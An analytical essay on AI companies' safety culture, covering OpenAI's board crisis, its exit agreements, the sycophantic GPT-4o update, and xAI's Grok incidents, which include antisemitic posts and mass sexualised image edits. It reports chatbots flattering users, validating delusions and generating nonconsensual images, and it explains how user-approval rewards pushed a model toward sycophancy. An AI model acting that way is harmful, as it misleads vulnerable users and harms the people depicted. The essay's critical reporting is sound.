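On 21 October Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and Kirsch posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch said he had complained about it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. Nine days after the two went public, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November the company said it had dropped the lifelong part for new hires, but existing contracts stayed the same (IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest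 Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*).

British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. But one employee feared the clause would silence colleagues even if no court would enforce it. The sequence also fits an argument by Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI companies respond to public criticism partly because they fear losing staff. Meta likewise deleted its rules on romance with children only after Reuters asked about them.

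### Was Google ever cautious?

Google went from keeping LaMDA away from the public to releasing Bard in less than four months, with the same people in charge and the same family of models. The most likely explanation is that its earlier restraint depended mainly on having no serious rival. Google already dominated search, so a chatbot that made things up could harm its main business and would add little to it.

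More charitably, Google may have reasonably changed its mind after millions of people used ChatGPT, despite its flaws, without any obvious disaster. But the leaked remarks are about priorities and speed, and nobody in them argues that chatbots had turned out to be safer than Google thought. Journalists chose which remarks to print, so this is at best weak evidence against the charitable explanation.

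Google still kept its child safety threshold at 100% and limited Bard's first release, and its reviewers still recorded that the product wasn't ready. It is unclear whether those reviewers ever had the power to stop a launch. This wasn't tested while Google's leaders were in no hurry to release a chatbot. Argon doesn't settle the question either, because the leaders themselves chose to hold it back while a rival was doing the same. A better test would be a rival offering an equally capable model to everyone while Google's reviewers still advised against releasing Google's own.

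A rival's success explains less about Microsoft's release decisions than about Google's. Microsoft had a set of written principles, an ethics team and a joint safety board, and it was already pushing ahead in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, mainly because it saw a chance to take customers from Google.

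## OpenAI's releases from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's board of directors had, on paper, much more power than Google's reviewers, who may never have been able to stop a launch. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it later set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board stayed in control. The directors' first duty was to humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was neglecting that duty. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman. Less than five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

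### What the directors held against Altman

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Witnesses gave more detail under oath in the spring of 2026, when a jury heard Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk now owns a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers chose witnesses who would make Altman look untrustworthy.

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and one of the four directors, testified to "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Hayden Field, 2026) lists what she meant, including deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's procedures. In a 2024 interview, Toner had already accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board lacked confidence "that we were informed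 and could make informed decisions" (Courthouse News). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (testimony in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

Some of the complaints concerned releases. In December 2022 Altman assured the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the board had not approved the most contentious ones, such as letting customers retrain the model. The following year, according to memos by the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, Altman told Murati that a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no safety approval, and cited the company's top lawyer. When Murati asked the lawyer, he replied that he was confused about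 where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI has since called the matter "not a big deal". Neither lapse caused a known disaster, but directors cannot supervise releases well if they have to ask for the paperwork to learn whether a safety review took place.

Sutskever, who was also a director, had secretly gathered the evidence, much of it from Murati. It included phone photographs, apparently taken to avoid leaving a trace on company devices, and he sent his memos to the other directors as disappearing messages. One director later recalled that he was terrified. Anyone trying to remove a boss would be discreet, so his secrecy does not prove that OpenAI punished ordinary warnings. Still, if one of the company's founders was afraid to email his concerns, a junior tester had little reason to feel safer raising concerns.

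Not all of the people who helped remove Altman did so for safety reasons. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". In a list of complaints she wrote in September 2022, she described constant panic and changes of priority. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how they reached it.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider). The jury sided with him and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, not whether Altman had misled his directors. A law firm had earlier investigated the dismissal, and OpenAI announced in March 2024 that Altman would stay. Outsiders can't check the firm's findings because its lawyers reported orally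 to two new directors and never wrote a report.

### Why nearly everyone signed

By the Monday after the dismissal, more than 500 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to resign. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, whose chief executive had offered all of them jobs. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees had soon signed.

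Many of the employees who signed the letter liked Altman and believed in what he was building. Others feared for the company. The signers also complained that the directors had said destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, but few people want to hear that about their own workplace. Sutskever also signed, four days after supporting Altman's dismissal. He later said in a deposition that he had expected OpenAI to be destroyed if Altman did not return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told a jury that she signed because she thought her colleagues would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

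Employees also had a personal financial reason to want Altman back within days. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The money had not arrived, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* cites a source who said Thrive was still preparing the deal on the assumption that he would return.

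The threat to leave was partly a bluff. Employees told Business Insider afterwards that nobody wanted to work for Microsoft, which one of them called the slowest of the big companies. Microsoft's offer was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the equity they would lose. Wccftech, which relays these remarks, adds that some staff felt pressured to sign the open letter. Those who hesitated got pleading calls and messages from colleagues. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which draws on the same interviews, mentions both the prospect of losing money and the dislike of Microsoft's culture.

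So 97% is a poor measure of how many people thought the board was wrong. Signing the letter committed nobody to anything, and refusing became riskier as more people signed, because the 23 people whose names were missing would be easy to identify if Altman returned. By Monday evening, someone who privately agreed with the board would have had good reasons to sign. This is the coordination problem that Kovarik described, except that here it worked against the board, the one body that had tried to act.

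It is hard to say how much money mattered here, since loyalty, fear and the share sale were all reasons to make the same choice. Sutskever's case suggests that money was not the only motive, because he voted to dismiss Altman while holding a stake that was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Republic World. Campbell's reasons also had little to do with shares. However, fear for the company's mission is a more respectable motive to give in court than fear for one's savings, and the employees who talked about money did so anonymously.

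The directors made mistakes of their own. They removed a popular chief executive just before his staff could cash in their shares, warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand, and then, on legal advice, would not explain why. A summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, attributes their defeat to their failure to persuade executives and employees. Murati could have helped, since she had supplied much of the evidence, but her name came first on the staff letter. Toner testified that Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors took the dangers of AI more seriously than almost any other corporate board, but they misjudged how several hundred of the company's employees would react.

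The board had the power to act, but the staff did not regard its use as legitimate. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes such judgments of legitimacy as one of the ways culture works. After November 2023, any director who wanted to overrule Altman on a release would know that most of the directors who removed him had lost their seats.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, into a single week, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before anybody knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said the team had completed the tests but would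 not want to do it that way again.

The system card, published in August, rated the model low risk in every category except persuasion, where it was borderline medium. The testers may have expected this, because GPT-4o was faster and better at speech than GPT-4 but not vastly more capable. If so, a week of testing may have been enough. But the party invitations suggest that the result could not easily have changed the release date. After an uneventful summer, OpenAI could easily decide that a week would be enough for the next model too.

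Competitive pressure explains this episode better than it explains the board crisis. The launch came one day before Google's conference, which was probably not a coincidence, and OpenAI would have received less attention if it had launched a month later. But a delay would not have threatened the company's survival, and OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot in the world. Employees who thought the schedule was too tight had no way to extend it.

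### Jan Leike and the missing computers

Jan Leike resigned two days after the announcement. He and Sutskever, who left the same week, had led the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told reporters that it got between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes their account. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic.

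Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had joined Anthropic by the end of the month, so he was criticising a future competitor. But he had made the same complaint a year earlier, while still at OpenAI, in an email to directors after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that the company prioritised products and revenue first, research on making models more capable second, and safety third.

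The way an AI company allocates computing power is one of the better measures of what it values, because machines used for safety research cannot also serve customers or train the next model. If the four people are right, OpenAI delivered between a tenth and a twentieth of what it had promised. Money is an obvious explanation, but the company had made the promise voluntarily, and Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool". If executives did not expect to fulfil a promise that helped to keep worried researchers, that was worse than simply underfunding safety research.

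Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the superalignment team and spread its members among other groups. At the end of May it set up a committee of directors, including Altman, to oversee safety. Altman left the committee in September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

### Shares in exchange for silence

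In the same week as Leike's resignation, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the shares in OpenAI's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

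Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His statement may still be true, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. If so, people under him had drafted a threat to former colleagues' equity and sent it out for years without any objection reaching him. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

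In *Is OpenAI OK?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the damage continued after the apology. Even employees who accept that a rogue lawyer was to blame can no longer be sure that speaking up is safe, because there might be another. Gwern also says that OpenAI has kept the power to stop people from selling their shares, which can make the shares nearly worthless to anyone who needs the money. Gwern is a severe critic outside the company, and the essay's wider theory, that OpenAI had already begun to decay, is speculation.

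The agreements also make it hard to interpret former employees' silence. Anyone who left before May 2024 and kept quiet may have been content or may have been protecting their savings. The public record of OpenAI's early years is therefore probably too favorable. The surge in criticism after May 2024 may partly reflect the end of the ban, so it does not by itself show that the company got worse that year. Google's lifelong clause, which its researchers challenged two years later, makes it similarly hard to judge Google by the number of its critics.

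Neither competition nor ignorance explains the exit agreements well. When a former OpenAI researcher criticised the company's safety work, rivals gained little or nothing compared with what they could gain from launching a day earlier. OpenAI had some reason to protect its reputation, but a well-funded company can withstand critical blog posts. Of that spring's events, the agreements are the strongest evidence about OpenAI's culture, because they show what the company was prepared to do to stop bad news from getting out.

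More safety staff left that autumn. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024, partly because he wanted to write more freely. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and he did not expect the company's leaders to disagree. OpenAI disbanded his team. Campbell left at the end of the year, and she testified that about half of her team had left the company, although they could have looked for other jobs there. People left for different reasons, but their departures left OpenAI with a staff less worried about the risk.

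### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The company expected them to find it a subtle improvement and did not announce it in advance. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it. In one widely shared screenshot, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

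In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to release the update.

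The problem started in training. OpenAI adjusts a model by having it write answers, scoring them, and changing the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

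For example, suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change that raises the share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would see nothing wrong. Training then pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer, even if the margin is small.

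OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Automated tests measured its performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mostly at whether the model might help people with bad intentions, though OpenAI also tested its answers on subjects like suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and compared the two groups' ratings, preferences and usage.

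The new version of GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work had yet produced a test that a new version had to pass.

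OpenAI wrote that it "had a decision to make" and chose to launch because of the positive signals from users. It did not say in the post who made the choice or whether any of the testers argued against it. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the version had done well partly because people in the test were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The paper's sources also remembered the testers' doubts as more specific than OpenAI had described, and said that the model had seemed too eager to validate users and keep them talking. If their memory is accurate, the testers had identified the specific problem before the launch.

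The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then asked users whether they approved. The test was therefore likely to favour the sycophancy it should have caught, a problem OpenAI mentions only in passing. It also reported averages, which can hide harm to the few people most at risk from a flattering chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a hypothetical test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and they might well be pleased with a chatbot that took their ideas seriously. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and 0.07% of them is 350,000 people.

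OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It had reached all users by Friday. On Sunday, after two days of watching how people used it, staff concluded that something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The ability to withdraw a model this quickly is the best argument for iterative deployment, since few industries can recall a product from hundreds of millions of people in a day.

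OpenAI also changed its rules so that reviewers would treat sycophancy, deception, unreliability and other behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It promised tests for sycophancy, an extra trial phase for volunteers, and announcements of small updates as well as large ones. These are the right changes if testers' impressions prevail next time, which will depend on whether managers are willing to delay a popular model because a few testers feel uneasy about it.

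OpenAI's first explanation, a few days earlier, had been much shorter. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second explanation, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after investigating an outage well. The comparison is fair, since engineers publish such reports so that others can learn from them, and few companies describe in public how they overruled their own testers. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, a week after the event, and left out whatever its managers had said to one another about growth.

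Honest error explains more of this episode than of the others, but not all of it. Staff did run tests, the danger was hard to see in the figures, and the company admitted the mistake within days. Nothing in its account suggests that a rival's launch or a deadline played a part. But the testers' doubts reached the people who decided, and they chose to rely on the numbers instead. Those numbers mostly measured whether users liked the product, which is roughly what brings in revenue. Money could therefore influence the launch without anyone being greedy, because it had already influenced what the company measured. The technology workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had described a similar bias towards engagement two years earlier.

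Near the end of its post, OpenAI admits that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", and that this use had not been "a primary focus". Its blocking tests dealt mainly with users who meant harm. The people who designed the tests were less familiar with lonely or confused users who trusted the chatbot. This was a failure of social judgement, though the people responsible seem to have wanted to get it right.

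### What happened to users

It is harder to say how much harm the update did. It was available for less than a week, and even before its release people had reported delusions that ChatGPT encouraged. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them into delusions. One of them, an accountant in Manhattan, had his worst conversations in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so the version it restored could evidently encourage delusions too.

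The best-known lawsuit also concerns the older version. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024 to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times and that he got around its safeguards.

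The claim about rushed tests is weaker than it sounds, because the tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were designed to find catastrophic dangers such as weapons. Another month of them would probably have revealed nothing about the danger to a teenager in despair. The company's choice of what to test for was more at fault. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, which is close to what the imaginary tester wrote in her memo about eating disorders. If anybody at OpenAI wrote such a memo before April 2025, the lawsuits may make it public, and it would be the best documentary evidence of whether the company was ignorant or indifferent.

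Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The same month, *The New York Times* counted nearly 50 people who had had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom had died. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have fallen ill without a chatbot, and neither the lawsuits nor the newspaper's count shows how many. The transcripts are better evidence than the totals because they record what the model wrote to people who were plainly in trouble. No court had ruled on these claims at the time.

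OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious. When it replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some users said they had lost a friend. A company that gives people what they ask for will struggle to withdraw a product from customers who depend on it too much.

### Good colleagues and a bias to action

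Most accounts of OpenAI's culture come from people who left because they objected to something, but Calvin French-Owen left without a grievance. An experienced founder, he joined as an engineer in 2024, stayed for just over a year and helped build the company's coding agent, Codex. In his July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, he wrote that the company had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 people in that time, which put him in "the top 30% by tenure" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

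French-Owen thought everybody he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing, whatever the press said. He described a company with a strong bias to action, where people at any level could start a project without asking permission, several teams might unknowingly build the same thing, and leaders changed direction as soon as they learned something new. His team wrote and launched Codex in seven weeks. He also found more safety work than outsiders assume, most of it on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and he wished the company would publish more of it.

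*Calvin's reflections on OpenAI* compares the company to the early Meta, saying both had a hugely popular product, immature internal systems and a wish to move quickly. It also says that many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta. Calvin meant the comparison mostly as praise, though a reader of Wynn-Williams's memoir might see it less favorably.

French-Owen worked on a product for programmers, so he was poorly placed to see how managers treated testers of ChatGPT's personality, and he had good reason to stay on good terms with former colleagues. But his account fits OpenAI's explanation of the April update better than the darker accounts do. When a company triples in size in a year, about two-thirds of its staff have been there for about a year or less. Most of them may mean well, but few will remember why somebody once thought a test was necessary, and the company lets them act first.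 This bias to action also helps explain the quick rollback. It fits the exit agreements much less well, because somebody had to write those carefully and keep using them.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in *The New York Times* and compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she feared that advertising would eventually exploit what they had shared. OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself and expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but she worried that the income would give the company a growing reason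 to break them.

This bears on the promise OpenAI made after the April update. A company that depends on subscriptions already gains when people enjoy talking to its chatbot. If it also sells advertisements, it gains from every extra hour they spend with it, so acting on a tester's unease about a popular new version will cost it more.

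## xAI and the Grok chatbot

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and nobody there seems to have had the power over him that OpenAI's directors formally had over Altman. His tastes shaped Grok from the start. In November 2023, xAI announced it as a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" other systems reject, as quoted in The Verge's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*. In August 2024, Musk called a new version "the most fun AI in the world". Goldman (2024) attributed the fun to a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails.

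Musk argues that other chatbots are over-restricted. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks their makers have made them "woke" and says Grok should be "maximally truth-seeking". He has also complained, in a post that Maginative reproduced, that the internet contains much more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense. If so, a chatbot that learns from it could lean left without anyone choosing that. His argument is partly reasonable, because a chatbot that refuses to write a novelist's murder scene or answer a nurse's question about lethal doses fails people who mean no harm. Adults who dislike such refusals benefit from having one permissive product among several cautious ones.

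Grok did not always live up to the slogan. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a recruit from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said Musk had not been involved and the company had removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter checks on such changes.

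### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "significantly improved" Grok, according to KnowTechie. Late on 7 July the company updated code for the version of Grok that replies to users on X, Musk's social network. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made hostile remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

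xAI's apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprinted, blamed old code that had been active for 16 hours. The code had made Grok susceptible to other people's posts on X, including extremist ones, and the company said the underlying language model was not at fault. By xAI's account, the update had also given Grok an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

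Grok's praise of Hitler was probably an accident, since nobody at xAI seems to have wanted it and the company stopped it within a day. Old code explains how the instruction behind it got into Grok, but somebody had written that instruction, and it matched the owner's wish for a chatbot that doesn't mind giving offence. xAI also knew from incidents in February and May that a few lines of instructions could change what Grok told everyone. xAI did not explain in its apology why the checks it had promised in May had missed this change.

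### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, and published no system card with it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the company had committed itself to openness about its models' abilities and risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible".

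Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, which Barak said had made him reluctant to post. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* also listed the rivals' lapses, such as OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. Marks conceded that the other companies had problems but claimed that xAI, unlike them, did nothing to assess safety before a release. His claim was probably too strong, since Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. Hendrycks gave no results, so nobody outside the company could judge the tests.

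Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. This explanation is plausible, and it means the owner's views could reach users without anybody asking for that. xAI then added an instruction telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, which Willison found in the published changes.

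Later that summer xAI published its first model card and a Risk Management Framework. To guard against a model that pursues its own aims, the framework required a "dishonesty rate" below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks such a model would pose. The 50% threshold is also very lenient.

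### The engineer who says he was fired for his warnings

The engineer Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and lost his job in September 2025. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owned xAI by then. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, give their account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

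According to the complaint, Kim told his superiors from December 2024 onwards that safety work lacked staff and attention, and that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In June 2025 he began studying Grok's political and racial biases with Hendrycks, and he warned Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and a co-founder of xAI, about them. Ba allegedly resisted guardrails for Grok 4, called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". On 12 September Kim briefed Musk on his work. Three days later, shortly before Kim was due to present it to xAI's leaders, Ba dismissed him. Hendrycks objected by phone during the meeting. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply.

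Kim wants damages and lost shares, so he has reason to present his warnings as prophetic. His complaint about racial bias fell well short of predicting that Grok would praise Hitler. Hendrycks, who supported him, also directs the Center for AI Safety, which made Kim its president shortly before he sued. Bellan (2026) asked xAI, SpaceX and Ba for comment for *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, but the two companies did not immediately respond.

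If Ba did say those things, he fits none of Kovarik's mechanisms well. He would be someone who took the danger seriously, thought it unavoidable and concluded that caution was pointless. A company that hired only people worried about extinction could still end up with managers like that.

According to the complaint, Musk wanted proper tests and had to intervene in August 2025 when Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required by EU rules. Former employees, however, describe an owner who hated restrictions. Both accounts could be right if Musk wanted models tested for weapons risks but regarded refusals on political and sexual topics as censorship.

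### Undressing strangers on request

Musk left his government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told them that Musk promoted a new measure in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. OpenAI's flattering update had come partly from a measure of users' approval. At xAI, Musk had chosen time spent as a goal, and the instructions for the company's new AI companions followed from that goal. One companion, Ani, was instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration".

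xAI also loosened its rules on sexual material. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip such material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer that had changed. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Here the tester's memo existed in several copies, months before the scandal.

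In December xAI added its image editing to X, so anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph and publicly ask Grok to alter it. Around then, Musk held a meeting where he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator, according to a source quoted in Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. At about the same time, three senior people who worked on safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving, though we don't know whether the meeting was the reason.

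Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok on X in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

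The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, which would mean about three million in total. It also found 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen the range. Musk had sued the nonprofit in 2023; a court dismissed his case, and an appeal was pending.

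These totals are not counts of victims. The Center included images of people in swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that the Center had not examined the prompts, the original photographs, or whether anyone had consented. Some of the first requests came from adult performers advertising themselves. But many women clearly had not agreed, and on 5 January one wrote "Immediately delete this" under her altered picture.

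### Two weeks to restrict it

On 1 January an xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. On 8 January the company limited image generation on X to paying customers, which reduced the number of images, but critics complained that xAI was charging for the abuse. The company blocked revealing images of real people on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The block covered only Grok's account on X, and Conger and colleagues found eight days later that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

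In July xAI had silenced Grok within a day after it praised Hitler. It could presumably have switched off image editing just as quickly on 1 January, even if a small company might need two weeks to build a good filter. Meanwhile Musk was boasting that Grok had reached the top of the App Store in one country after another, and daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same days of December.

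Hardly anyone below Musk could have acted on warnings about Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI's own safety team, which dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. Safety staff at X had little or no say over what Grok posted, and some struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Gold's sources said employees had told Musk himself about their concerns over inappropriate content. As at Meta, the warnings seem to have reached the one person who could have acted on them.

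### Accident, tolerated risk or wanted feature

Musk suggested that what happened was an accident, saying that Grok refuses illegal requests, that people sometimes trick it by "adversarial hacking", and that xAI then fixes the bug. Some users surely did trick it, but if the employee's estimate is even roughly right, most didn't need to. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan a photograph for children and make the model more careful if it finds any. He added that such guardrails slow the product down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI therefore faced a real tradeoff, and it made a different choice from its larger rivals.

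xAI wanted Grok to produce sexual content. It trained Grok on explicit conversations and wrote sex into Ani's instructions, and in August 2025 Musk defended Grok's "spicy mode" by saying that such things had helped VHS succeed. Pictures of real people in bikinis were at least welcome, since Musk shared them himself. Nothing public suggests that anyone at xAI wanted sexual images of children. The company's policy prohibited them, and X suspended some accounts that asked for them. But xAI's staff had identified that risk and the company released the tool anyway, so "tolerated risk" seems the right description for those images.

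Musk's argument about over-restriction concerns what adults may ask for and read, so it doesn't cover these pictures, because the woman in the photograph had made no request. He appears to accept this distinction, since the standard he set out for American users allowed partial nudity only of "imaginary adult humans". Grok's output on X also failed to meet that standard.

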